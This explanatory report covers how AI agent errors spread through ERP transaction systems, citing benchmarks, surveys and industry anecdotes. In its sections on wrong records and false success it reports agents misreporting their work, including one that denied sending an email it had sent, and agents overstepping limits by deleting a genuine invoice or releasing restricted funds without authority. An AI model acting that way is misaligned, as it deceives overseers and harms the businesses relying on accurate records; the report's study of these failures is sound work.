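# How AI agent errors spread through enterprise transaction systems and where they get caught

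## What are enterprise transaction systems, and what do AI agents do in them?

An enterprise transaction system is software in which a company records its business, such as the goods it has ordered, the stock in its warehouse, the wages it has paid and the money it owes. The main kind is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs purchasing, stock, sales, payroll and accounting on one shared database. When a warehouse clerk enters a delivery, the buyers and accountants can see it at once. SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Workday sell well-known ERP systems. Researchers often use Odoo because anyone can run many copies of its free open-source edition.

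Companies usually treat the ERP database as their system of record, the version they accept as correct when two files differ. But they often have more than one such database. According to Forrester's *Agentic ERP Won't Scale Until CIOs Control The Proof, The Price*, only 7% of the managers who make decisions about ERP run a single copy of it. The rest work with regional versions and systems that came with an acquisition, which may define the same business term differently.

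Companies have only recently started using AI agents in this software. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that works through a task in steps and uses software tools to read and change records. It might open an invoice, identify the supplier, choose an account to charge and fill in the form that a clerk would otherwise fill in.

### One purchase, from request to ledger

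Suppose a factory's maintenance team needs 40 pump seals at €25 each. The purchase leaves a trail of records, and each takes most of its contents from an earlier one. Details differ between products and companies, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Record | What the software copies into it | What someone adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase request | Product description and usual price, from the product's standing record | Product number, quantity, date needed, account to charge |
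| Purchase order | Product, quantity, date and account, from the request; address and payment terms, from the supplier's standing record | Supplier, agreed price |
| Goods receipt | Order number, product and price, from the order | Quantity that actually arrived, date |
| Supplier invoice | Supplier, product, price and account, from the order; quantity, from the receipt | Supplier's invoice number and date, amount billed, tax |
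| Payment | Supplier, amount and due date, from the invoice; bank details, from the supplier's standing record | Payment date, bank account to pay from |
| Ledger entries | Amounts and accounts, from the receipt, the invoice and the payment | Normally nothing |

Someone picks the account to charge once, on the request, and it reaches the company's books weeks later, possibly without anyone having looked at it again. Quantity and price get more attention because many companies compare the order, the receipt and the invoice before they pay, which accountants call the three-way match.

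A lot of spending happens without the early steps. Companies often receive invoices for rent, electricity and legal advice with no matching purchase order. With no order to copy from, someone has to read the invoice and decide who the supplier is, which account to charge and how to treat the tax, and this work is well suited to an agent.

The standing records in the table are called master data. They hold the supplier, product, price and bank details that many transactions reuse. A transaction is the record of one business event, such as the order for the seals. A wrong quantity on an order affects that order, but a wrong bank account in a supplier's master record affects every payment to that supplier until someone corrects it.

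### Double entry, posting and reversal

The accounts follow the purchase through double entry, a method in which every event touches at least two accounts, with a debit on one side and an equal credit on the other. A debit increases something the company owns or reduces something it owes, and a credit does the opposite. Leaving tax aside, the seals produce three pairs of entries:

- When the goods arrive, the software debits the stock account €1,000 and credits €1,000 to a holding account for goods that have come in without an invoice.
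- When the invoice arrives, the software debits the holding account, which goes back to zero, and credits the account for money owed to suppliers.
- When the company pays, the software debits that supplier account and credits the bank account.

At the end, the company has €1,000 more in seals and €1,000 less in the bank. All these lines sit in the general ledger, the central set of accounts that accountants use to prepare the financial statements. Total debits must equal total credits, and the software rejects any entry that does not balance. This check catches a missing line or a mistyped digit on one side, but it doesn't catch a €1,000 debit to the wrong account, because the totals still match.

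Until a record is posted, or entered in the ledger, it is a draft that people with the right permissions can change or delete. After posting, they normally correct a mistake by posting a reversal, which is an equal and opposite entry that cancels the original, and then a correct entry. All three entries stay on file. A reversal corrects the accounts but does not recover money the bank has already sent.

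Some steps also start automatically. When a purchase request changes to "submitted", the software routes it to a manager based on the amount and department. When the stock of seals falls below a set minimum, the software can create a new purchase request. When an invoice changes to "approved", the next payment run includes it. Companies used workflows like these long before they had agents, but because of them, an agent's change to one field can start several further steps, whether or not the agent's instructions mention them.

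ERP software checks entries mostly for correct form. A supplier field, for instance, may require the number of an existing supplier, but it cannot check whether that supplier sent the invoice. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested agents on a fictional company in Odoo and found that the built-in checks rejected badly formed entries but did not flag ones that broke company policy. A valid-but-wrong entry is one that the software accepts because its form is correct, although it misstates the facts or breaks a company rule.

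### How an agent differs from older automation

Automation in finance is decades old. Most of it follows fixed rules, such as approving an invoice if it matches the order to within 2%, or sending it to the department head if the amount exceeds €5,000. A later variety, robotic process automation, uses scripts that click through screens as a person would. *FinRobot* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes both as effective in stable, repetitive work but poor at handling exceptions and processes that cross departments. The paper promotes its own agent system, but this description is fair. A fixed rule needs its input in the expected place and format, so it can't process an invoice line that reads "40 seals as agreed with Jan, less the two returned".

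An agent can interpret that sentence and find its own way through the software. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that processes invoices in Dynamics 365 Business Central, Microsoft's ERP product for small and medium-sized companies. The agent reads the captions and tooltips on each page, decides on the next step and enters data as a user would, without a route scripted in advance. If the software rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try again with different input. This helps when a date is in the wrong format, but it also makes rejections a weaker safeguard against errors. A message that would have stopped a script can help an agent find input that the software accepts, even though that input may still be false.

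The other difference is that a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input every time, even when that answer is wrong, which makes the fault easy to trace. A language model usually picks each next word with some randomness from a range of likely ones, so an agent may treat two identical invoices differently. The data an agent uses can also change. The Payables Agent draws on a company's past invoices when it suggests an account, so identical invoices arriving in January and June may get different suggestions. Researchers have to allow for this variation when they test agents. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) ran each agent five times on every task and plotted the uncertainty across runs.

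Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises executives, tells finance chiefs that the risk with an agent lies in the whole process as well as in the final output. It says the finance team should therefore be able to reconstruct what the agent planned, what data it opened and what it produced on every run. For a fixed rule, a copy of the rule and the input would be enough.

### Three levels of authority

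Two companies using the same model can run very different risks, depending on what each allows it to do. Forrester's note on ERP divides agents into advisory, supervised and autonomous ones. It advises companies to expand their use of advisory agents now and hold back autonomous ones until they can prove who handles exceptions and how to undo an action. An advisory agent suggests a value for a record, a supervised agent prepares an entry for a person to approve, and an autonomous agent posts or routes the transaction unaided.

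**Suggesting a value.** Microsoft's Payables Agent proposes a general ledger account for each line of an invoice. *FAQ for Payables Agent* explains that the agent matches the line's wording against the company's list of accounts and its past transactions. It can also recommend spreading a cost over several months. The user sees the proposal with a short explanation and keeps or changes it. Microsoft warns that the account suggestions and supplier matches can be wrong and tells users to review them all.

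**Preparing an entry for approval.** The same product goes on to build the whole invoice:

1. The agent watches a mailbox and picks up each email with a PDF attached.
2. A text-recognition service extracts the supplier's details, dates, amounts and lines.
3. The agent looks for the supplier in the master data, by tax registration number or by similarity of name and address, and falls back on an AI search of past transactions if exact matching fails.
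4. It fills in a draft invoice and marks the fields that need review.
5. A person reviews the draft, and the agent turns it into a purchase invoice that is ready for approval and posting.

If the agent cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks a person, who may tell it to create a new supplier record from the details on the invoice. The new record starts out blocked, so nobody can process an invoice against it until someone lifts the block. Microsoft says this is because companies usually confirm a new supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department, and the agent has no part in that.

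The agent does not support purchase order matching, approval flows or anomaly detection. It fills in a draft from the supplier's PDF and the company's history, so any comparison with an order has to happen elsewhere. Microsoft states that the agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, but its documentation is less clear about how much review comes before posting. According to the FAQ, a person must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. The overview instead describes review as dependent on settings and the agent's confidence, and adds that Microsoft intends to make optional some steps that are compulsory in the public preview. Whether the agent only prepares an entry or completes it unaided may therefore depend on a setting that an administrator can change.

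In other designs, a person makes the decision and the agent carries it out. *Agentic AI to manage ERP Exceptions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, for companies that run SAP, covers exceptions, which are transactions that a check has stopped and sent to someone for a decision. When an invoice doesn't match its order, the agent finds the right order number, and an employee reviews and approves the finding. The agent then processes the transaction, so the employee has judged a summary and may never have opened the entry.

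The AWS guide also covers the close of an accounting period, when a company reconciles its balances and completes its books. It says an agent can carry out several, most or all of the steps "with or without a human in the loop", including bank reconciliation, depreciation and the consolidation of ledgers. But this is a cloud supplier's list of possible uses, and it lacks the detail on settings and limits that Microsoft publishes for a product it already sells.

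Researchers have studied agents with this much freedom more closely in test companies. Ivanov and colleagues gave their agents database credentials and a command line, then set goals such as filling two furniture orders within a deadline and a budget. The agents wrote their own code and created confirmed sales, manufacturing and purchase orders without anyone approving them. They did well on simple jobs and much worse on complicated ones. In a larger test by Rana and Ivanov, agents followed every rule and instruction in only 25.9% of trials, using models that their makers have since replaced.

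An agent's authority also determines which internal controls its mistakes must pass through before they reach the accounting records. Internal controls are the checks and rules that keep records and payments correct and authorised. Accountants group them by when they act.

A preventive control acts before a transaction takes effect. For example, the block on a new supplier record in Business Central stops any invoice from going through until a person lifts it.

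A detective control is a check for errors after a transaction has taken effect. One example is the monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement, which reveals a wrong payment only after the money has left the account.

When a company lets an agent post transactions without human review, it removes a preventive control, so the detective controls have to catch any errors the automated checks miss.

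### How widely companies use agents in late 2026

Published figures for the use of agents run from 3% to 79%, and much of the spread comes from what each survey counted. The highest figure comes from a survey by Genpact, a company that runs finance and other business processes for large clients. Of 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 79% reported AI agents in production. However, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), Genpact's research lead said respondents could count chatbots and writing assistants that carried out no work across departments. Only 20% said their organisations used agents broadly and consistently. In a report on trust in AI, Genpact found that 22% of organisations were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy or autonomy over a whole domain.

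The consultancy McKinsey distinguished trials from live use more carefully in its survey of 1,719 people in May and June, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It separated experimenting and piloting from scaling, and defined agents as systems that plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

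Most of that activity is outside the ERP system. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the same survey, reports that IT leads, with 12% of respondents scaling agents there, compared with 5% in strategy and corporate finance, 5% in supply chain and inventory management, and 3% in manufacturing. These categories only loosely match transaction work, since some companies process invoices in a service centre that a respondent might not count as corporate finance. Also, of the 1,490 people who described their own use of AI at work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers, who may not know which pilots their clerks have stopped using.

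Official statistics show a similar pattern, although they cover all AI, not just agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey answered by about 117,000 businesses, roughly one in ten of those asked. About 18% of firms were using AI in April 2026. Sourcing, production and distribution, which generate much of the traffic in an ERP system, were among the functions where firms were least likely to use it. Large firms are well ahead here too. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI.

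Finance departments are moving from trials to live use of AI, but more slowly than they had planned. Gartner (2026) surveyed 204 finance leaders in March, and 63% of finance organisations said putting AI into use had taken longer than expected in 2025.

Forrester's *Building An AI-Ready Finance Function* (2026) surveyed 1,279 finance decision-makers about how much work AI carries out, which is the closest thing to a measure of its authority. Airwallex, a payments company that sells software to finance departments, paid for the study and had some interest in showing growing demand. Respondents said that AI handled simple or pre-configured tasks in 63% of their core workflows on average. They said it ran 11% of workflows autonomously, with minimal human input, and expected that share to reach 16% within a year.

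## What mistakes do AI agents make when they fill in fields and route transactions?

Most of the detailed evidence on agents' mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known right answers. Researchers set up a fictional company, give an agent an office task and compare the records it leaves with those a correct solution would leave. They also log the agent's steps, so they can often trace a wrong record to the step that caused it.

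The mistakes fall into seven types. In the purchase of 40 pump seals from the previous section, they might look like this:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Malformed entry | The agent types "forty" into a field that takes only digits |
| Valid-but-wrong value | It charges the seals to office supplies |
| Wrong record | It adds the seals to an old order, or orders them from another supplier with a similar name |
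| Broken company rule | It buys from a supplier the company has not approved |
| Omitted step | It fills in the order and never confirms it |
| Wrong recipient | It sends the request to a manager in another department |
| False report of success | It reports that the order has gone out when the order is still a draft |

The types overlap, since an entry in the wrong account may also break a rule. The software reliably stops only malformed entries, and the other six types can all leave records that look normal.

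### How often agents get a whole task right

The 25.9% figure in the previous section comes from ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo that Rana and Ivanov released in May 2026. In one of the easy tasks, four customers want a total of 32 office privacy panels within six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27. The agent has to buy the other five in time, and company policy requires a margin of at least 28.7% on newly bought stock. Two of the four suppliers deliver too late. An express supplier would send as few as three panels within three days, but at $380.63 each, against a selling price of $442.85, the margin is only 14%. The last supplier is cheap and quick enough but sells at least 11 at a time, so the right answer is to order 11 panels.

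After each run, a program checks the database against an average of 84 conditions per task. Agents satisfied every hard constraint, such as deadlines, order minimums and margins, in 25.9% of trials. In 17.4% of trials they also reached the best possible result, which for most tasks meant the lowest spending.

Both figures are averages over ten pairings of a model with a way of operating Odoo, and results varied widely between pairings. Rana and Ivanov tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and three Chinese models, GLM-5.1, GLM-5V-Turbo and Kimi K2.5. Some agents wrote code that exchanged data with Odoo directly, some worked in a web browser from a text description of each page, and some clicked and typed based on screenshots. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 writing code, satisfied all the constraints in 59.2% of trials and reached the optimum in 36.5%. With screenshots, GPT-5.5's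 rates fell to 9.5% and 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a much smaller drop, satisfying all the constraints in 42.5% of trials with code and 34.0% with screenshots. GLM-5V-Turbo and Kimi K2.5 did so badly with screenshots that Rana and Ivanov stopped those runs early and left them out of the averages.

The way an agent operates the software can therefore matter as much as the model it uses. Microsoft's Payables Agent also works through the pages a user sees, but Microsoft designed it for one job in its own product, so these scores may not apply to it.

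Agents usually failed by violating a constraint rather than by producing an expensive plan. When they satisfied all the constraints, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 relative to the optimum.

Accounting tasks are hard for agents too. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Mercor and Ramp released in July 2026. Its 160 tasks, such as reconciling an account or posting a supplier's bill, are set in ten fictional companies at the end of a month. Accountants wrote an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, met 52.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%. Scores for the other six models ranged from 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 down to 24.4% for Qwen3.5-397B.

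A half-correct reconciliation is of limited use, so Benchek and colleagues also counted the tasks each model got completely right. Each model attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got the most tasks right at least once (21.5%, Pass@8), and GPT-5.6 Sol got the most right all eight times (2.6%, Pass^8).

The share of tasks an agent gets right in a single run is closer to how a company would use it than pass@8 or pass^8, and the best model there, Claude Fable 5, reached 9.5%. Pass@8 is too lenient because a company has no answer key for picking the best of eight attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of getting a task right on each run would get all eight right only 43% of the time, which makes pass^8 too strict.

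The scores are low partly because of how the team chose the tasks. It started with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept only the fictional companies on which three of those models did worst. The models would probably score much higher on ordinary month-end work. The tasks are solvable, though. When independent accountants worked through 20 of them using the same files, they differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* also reports that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of tasks.

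Agents do better at simple jobs. In their earlier Odoo case study, Ivanov and colleagues first gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten easy tasks, such as creating an order for one or two customers or choosing the cheapest supplier, and it scored above 80%. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports a similar pattern in a test by DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software. The best of 19 general models, listed as ChatGPT 5.4, scored 77.3% overall. A DualEntry engineer said a model could score 92% at picking the account for a bank charge but only 30–40% at writing a complete journal entry. DualEntry competes with general models and has a reason to stress their weaknesses, but the other tests also show a gap between choosing one value and writing a whole record.

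Scores like these also go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5 beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, by more than eight points on the accounting tasks, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

### Malformed entries

An entry is malformed if, for example, it puts text in a number field, omits a required value or uses a field name that doesn't exist. Such errors still held back GPT-5, a leading model, in the Odoo case study. Its business plans were at least as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it scored lower because it struggled to send Odoo correct instructions.

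Small and cheap models still have this problem. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EntCollabBench, which simulates an organisation with 11 agents in six departments. It covers IT support, personnel, customer service, software development and approvals. It has no general ledger, but as in an ERP system, the agents update shared records, assign tasks and pass requests on. Yu and colleagues ran it with 12 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Qwen3.5, MiniMax-M2.7 and MiMo-V2-Flash.

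Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often chose the right action but wrote the field name as "work_notes" instead of "worknotes". The smallest Qwen model often stopped after reading the list of available tools, and it completed none of the tasks that required changing records. MiniMax-M2.7 sometimes wrote text that looked like a command to a tool, but no tool ran.

Tool errors have become rare among the strongest models. A capable agent can usually correct a malformed entry from the error message. Benchek and colleagues used an AI judge to sort 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models they tested into categories that accountants had helped define. None of the runs were classified as tool errors, and 53 were classified as cases where the model had the information it needed but reasoned badly from it.

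### Valid-but-wrong values

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of entries that are valid but wrong. It tested 12 models in September 2026 on 118 crypto-asset transactions that seven real organisations had already entered in their books. Each model received the evidence about a transaction and the organisation's full list of accounts, typically about 570 of them. The benchmark then compared the model's journal entry with the one the organisation had posted. The models were Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and 4.6, Kimi K3, Muse Spark 1.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

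In the best of three attempts at each transaction, the models got the amounts right 97.8% of the time and chose correctly between debit and credit 98.1% of the time. But they identified the account that determined the accounting treatment only 56.3% of the time. Wrong entries usually had the right number of lines but used one account in place of another. Often the model had picked a general account where the organisation used a more specific one for that trading strategy or group company.

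Most of these entries would pass a check that debits equal credits. Khattab and colleagues tested their own scoring by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The altered entries still balanced, and they passed every check except the one that compared them with the right answer, which an ERP system doesn't have.

The 56.3% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary purchases. Crypto transactions are hard to classify, while the right account for a pump seal is much more obvious. Khattab and colleagues also measured agreement with what each organisation had posted, so some of the entries counted as wrong may have been defensible.

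Default values produce the same kind of error when an agent leaves a field blank. Yu and colleagues describe a task that called for a new incident report in the category "software". The agent left the category out, and the system filled in its default, "inquiry-help". The record was complete and looked plausible despite the wrong category.

Sometimes every field in a record is acceptable, but the record should not exist. In one ERP-Bench task, GPT-5.5, working from screenshots, determined that the warehouse already held enough stock for the only order it had to accept. It created a purchase order anyway, to have a document linked to the sale. While filling it in, the model noted that the price field showed $800.54 instead of the $865.41 it expected, and that the total had not changed with the quantity, but it still confirmed the order.

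Better instructions can correct some of these errors but introduce others. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, a collection of mishaps told by people in the accounting industry, Jason Bradley of the audit-software company Caseware describes adding written guidance to an agent for financial statements. Its score on basic classification questions rose from 71% to 100%, but its score on the simplest questions, which asked for definitions, fell from 86% to 76%.

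### Wrong records

An agent can enter valid values in the wrong record. Yu and colleagues asked one agent to update an existing incident with the identifier INC_051. The agent used a search function that expected a different kind of number, found nothing and concluded that the incident did not exist. It then created a new incident, INC_101. It correctly based a personnel case, a help article, an email and a meeting on the new record, but never updated the original. Several models made this mistake, with help articles as well as incidents.

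In the Odoo case study, the agent had to write off some LED boards with condensation damage. It inferred that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, and searched for a storage location called "Fridge". The company had no such location, and the boards were in the warehouse with everything else. When the search returned nothing, the agent assumed that someone had already thrown them away.

In both cases the search was faulty, and the agent took the empty result as a fact about the company. A clerk can make this mistake too, but one who can't find an incident the manager has just mentioned will probably ask about it.

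Agents can also delete genuine records. Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting-software company Sage, told Accounting Today about a test agent that kept a fictional company's books in a spreadsheet. When two invoices arrived from the same supplier for the same amount on the same day, the agent treated them as duplicates and deleted one without asking. Harris thought it was reasonable to suspect a duplicate but not to delete the invoice. This is one anecdote about an experiment, and records are easier to delete from a spreadsheet than from an ERP system.

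An agent that monitored sales at Edgefield Group, an accounting consultancy, also mistook legitimate payments for duplicates. A client had bought several of the firm's courses in an unusual pattern, and the agent took this for a billing error and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. The agent had read-only access, so the founder, Ellen Choi, could reject the refunds before any money moved.

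Most benchmarks provide little evidence of whether an agent would stop and ask in such cases. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, and Rana and Ivanov left out work that involves referring a decision to a person. Their scores therefore measure how well agents finish a job once they have started it.

### Broken company rules

Agents also break rules they have read and apparently understood. Ivanov and colleagues told their agent to order only from American suppliers. Each supplier's record in Odoo has a country field, but the agent wrote code that selected suppliers with "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" and similar words in their names. That code would accept a Canadian company called Northern Metals and reject a Texan one called Lone Star Metals. An order to the Canadian company would look normal in Odoo, because the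 software can't detect that the agent chose it for the word "Northern".

One of the accounting failures that Benchek and colleagues describe is similar. A fictional organisation could release a restricted $15,000 only with the donor's written authorisation. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a programme director as that authorisation and released the money. In both cases, the agent accepted something that only resembled the required evidence.

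Agents also sometimes fail to apply a rule. In the Odoo case study, company policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately. In harder purchasing tasks, it correctly looked up the required margins and delivery times but left them out of its plan.

ERP-Bench shows which conditions agents break most often. Rana and Ivanov counted each failed trial under every area in which it failed at least one check. Many trials failed in several areas, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

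| Area of failure | Writing code | Browser | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales orders missing, unconfirmed or at the wrong price | 13.1% | 66.0% | 47.4% |
| Goods or production too late | 68.9% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| Supplier, purchase price or quantity against the rules | 42.8% | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| Production plan not feasible | 35.0% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Missing links between records, wrong order status, invoicing errors or changes to unrelated records | 38.0% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

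The agent made timing errors whichever way it operated Odoo. In one trial that Rana and Ivanov traced in detail, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that the factory had to make 64 units, but scheduled production before the parts could arrive. It then recorded the parts as received before the suppliers' delivery dates. In a real company, the system would now list parts as in stock while they were still on their way, and anyone planning the next job would count on them.

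EntCollabBench tests rule-following more directly, through approvals. Three agents, one each for finance, legal matters and procurement, read a request and its supporting documents. Each must make a decision, such as approving, rejecting or asking for more documents, and cite the rule behind it. The 290 rules come from the public handbook of the software company GitLab and from the EU's data protection law.

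On single approvals, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in 80.0% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78.8%. When a request had to go through several reviews in a row, the best result was 40.0%, by GPT-5 mini, or eight of only 20 cases. To pass, an agent had to give the right decision, cite the right rules and flag any missing information, so some failures may have been correct decisions with a wrong citation. Such errors would matter more to an auditor than to the person waiting for approval.

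MiMo-V2-Flash got only 8.8% of the single approvals right, often because it never reached a decision. In one case it opened the same policy document 500 times, until the accumulated text exceeded the model's limit and the run crashed.

### Omitted steps and wrong recipients

The sales-order row in the table above mostly reflects orders that agents left unfinished. Agents working in a browser sometimes worked out the right quantities but left an order line blank or a quotation unconfirmed. In one traced trial, GPT-5.5 noticed that an order line was empty after it picked a product, but moved on to the next order without checking what Odoo had saved. Agents that wrote code had far fewer of these failures.

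An agent can also skip a source document. In an example from Benchek and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the costs that a law firm had advanced for its clients. The firm's separate record of those costs and the matching general ledger account both showed zero, so the model reported that they agreed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees in an expense account when they belonged in the account for client costs. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees from the client.

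Agents have more chances to miss a step when they pass work to one another. In EntCollabBench, each agent can use only its own department's systems and must hand over any other work. Some agents never did so. Others asked a colleague to update a help article without sending the text, or asked a tester to edit a file before anyone had created the place where it should go.

These losses add up over a long task. On three-stage workflows, averaged across models, 77.3% of runs were still fully correct after the first stage, 61.4% after the second and 24.5% after the third. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model overall, completed 78.3% of the individual stages but only 50.0% of the whole workflows. The last stage often consisted of an email, a calendar entry and one more handover. Agents failed at these seemingly easier steps because of small details, such as using a person's email address where the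 calendar system required the calendar's own name.

Routing to the wrong person is harder to measure because Yu and colleagues count it together with other wrong values. Their examples show that it can come from a misread instruction or from a made-up or mistaken identity. One task mentioned Alice Carter and Bob Davis and then called for a report in the name of "the former". GPT-5.4 misread this, searched the staff list for a person called Former Former, found nobody and stopped, so none of the three stages took place. In the identity errors, one agent assigned a personnel case to the wrong employee. Another invented a user number for an employee named Helen Zhou, and the assignment did not change.

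A case assigned to the wrong employee is harder to notice than the obvious gap left by GPT-5.4's failure, because the case looks complete and the person who should be working on it has no reason to know it exists.

### False reports of success

These mistakes would do less harm if the agent reported them. In the Odoo case study, the agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, poor or wrong. For instance, it declared the task complete after splitting up the holiday that should have been consecutive. The study covered 20 scenarios and two models from 2025, so current models may report false success less often, but later tests contain similar cases.

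In one EntCollabBench run, GPT-5.4 had to send an email, book a meeting and pass on an update to a help article. The calendar system rejected the meeting because the agent had given the wrong calendar name. The agent did not try again, and its final summary listed the email and the article but left out the meeting. In another run, an agent reported that it had reassigned a case, but the field in the database had not changed.

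Harris had a similar experience with Arthur. The agent, which had access to his inbox, saw an order and a shipping notice, concluded that he would be out when the parcel came, and emailed the seller to reschedule. When Harris asked about the email, the agent denied sending it and asked him for proof, and he then deleted the agent.

Ivanov and colleagues blame the feedback that agents receive. Odoo rejects badly formed entries but not bad business decisions, so the agent gets a lot of feedback about whether its code ran and very little about whether the business result was right. It then treats code that ran as proof of a correct result. They suggest that training makes this worse. Models learn to program on tasks where a passing test means success, and may carry that habit over to work where running the code is only a step toward the business result.

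The point about feedback fits the results well. The point about training is a reasonable guess, but it was not tested. A lack of feedback from the software can't explain the missing meeting, because the calendar system returned a clear error message and the agent left it out of its summary. Better error messages would therefore solve only part of the problem, and an employee who approves work based on an agent's summary may be approving something that never happened.

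Reading the records back after a change is more reliable, but it costs more because the model processes more tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers charge. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this repeatedly in EntCollabBench, and Yu and colleagues link this to its high accuracy. It completed one workflow after processing about 8.9 million tokens, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed the same workflow after processing about 600,000.

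## How accurate were company records before agents?

A 5% error rate for an AI agent could be much better or much worse than what a company had before, depending on how often clerks and older software got the same records wrong. Researchers have good figures for stock records in particular, because anyone can check them by counting the stock on the shelf.

### Stock records

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (Nicole DeHoratius and Ananth Raman, 2008) reports that 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of a large US retailer were inaccurate. A record counted as inaccurate if its quantity differed at all from the quantity in the store. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error was five units, or 35% of the stock on the shelf.

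Many of these errors began with ordinary store work. Chicago Booth's summary of a related paper by DeHoratius, Raman and Zeynep Ton describes a cashier who sells one lemon yogurt and one plain, and scans the lemon one twice. If both cost the same, the customer pays the right amount, but the store's records show one lemon yogurt too few and one plain too many. Stores also accepted deliveries from the chain's own warehouses without checking them closely. Records were more accurate for goods that came directly from suppliers, because store managers checked those deliveries against the invoices.

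Items that sold quickly had more errors, and expensive items had fewer. Errors were also more common in stores that packed in more stock and a wider range of products. Stores that counted their stock twice a year had far fewer errors than those that counted once.

Rekik and colleagues found almost the same error rate at a British grocer. Of about 140,000 records from 11 stores, 64.7% were wrong, with 39.4% overstating the stock and 25.3% understating it. Most errors were small, and 90% of records were within ten units of the true figure. Errors tended to be larger when a store held more of an item. Fresh food had somewhat larger errors than other goods, and items often on promotion had slightly smaller ones, possibly because staff watched them more closely.

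The grocer then recounted everything in one store and left a similar store alone. Over the next two months, the recount raised sales by about 11%, and the whole gain came from items whose stock the records had overstated. A likely explanation is that the software had not reordered goods it listed as available. But the comparison covered only two stores, and a crew tidied the shelves before the count, which may also have raised sales.

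The 65% figure does not apply everywhere. Rekik and colleagues cite a US clothing retailer where about 80% of records were correct over several counts. The 65% figure also includes many harmless errors. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik reviewed 37 papers and interviewed 25 retail executives for *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies* (2025), and found little agreement on what counts as an inaccurate record. The most common measures only sort records into right and wrong. If a store sells hundreds of cans of beans and its record is off by five, that record counts as wrong, just like the record of a store that has run out without knowing it.

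Stock records can also become wrong even when every entry is correct, because goods get stolen, spoil or end up on the wrong shelf. The 65% figure is therefore a better guide to the data an agent will read than to clerks' typing mistakes.

### Managers' checks of their own records

For *Assessing data quality*, Nagle, Redman and Sammon (2020) collected 75 assessments from a wide range of organisations over two years. According to *Only 3% of companies have data that passes quality standards tests* in Becker's Hospital Review, each manager took the last 100 units of work the department had completed and chose 10 to 15 critical attributes. The team then marked the obvious errors and counted the error-free records to get a score out of 100. On average, 47% of records had at least one critical error. Only 3% of the scores reached 97, the level Nagle and colleagues considered acceptable.

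These 75 assessments are hard to generalise from. Managers chose which attributes to check and teams marked their own work, so the same score may mean different things in two departments. People who agree to such an exercise may already suspect a problem, which would raise the average error rate. But the teams looked only for obvious errors, so they probably missed many valid-but-wrong entries, such as a plausible charge to the wrong account.

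### Errors per field, per record and per transaction

The 47% figure is a share of records, while studies of data entry usually measure errors per field. A small error rate per field can produce a much larger one per record. If each field has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 9.5% of records with 20 fields will contain at least one error (1 − 0.995^20).

Medical researchers have measured error rates per data field. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The last column below shows the same calculation for a record with 20 fields.

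| Method | Fields wrong | Records with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Two people type in the same form and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| One person types in a form | 0.29% | 5.6% |
| Software scans a paper form | 0.74% | 13.8% |
| Someone finds the values in a patient's medical records | 6.57% | 74.3% |

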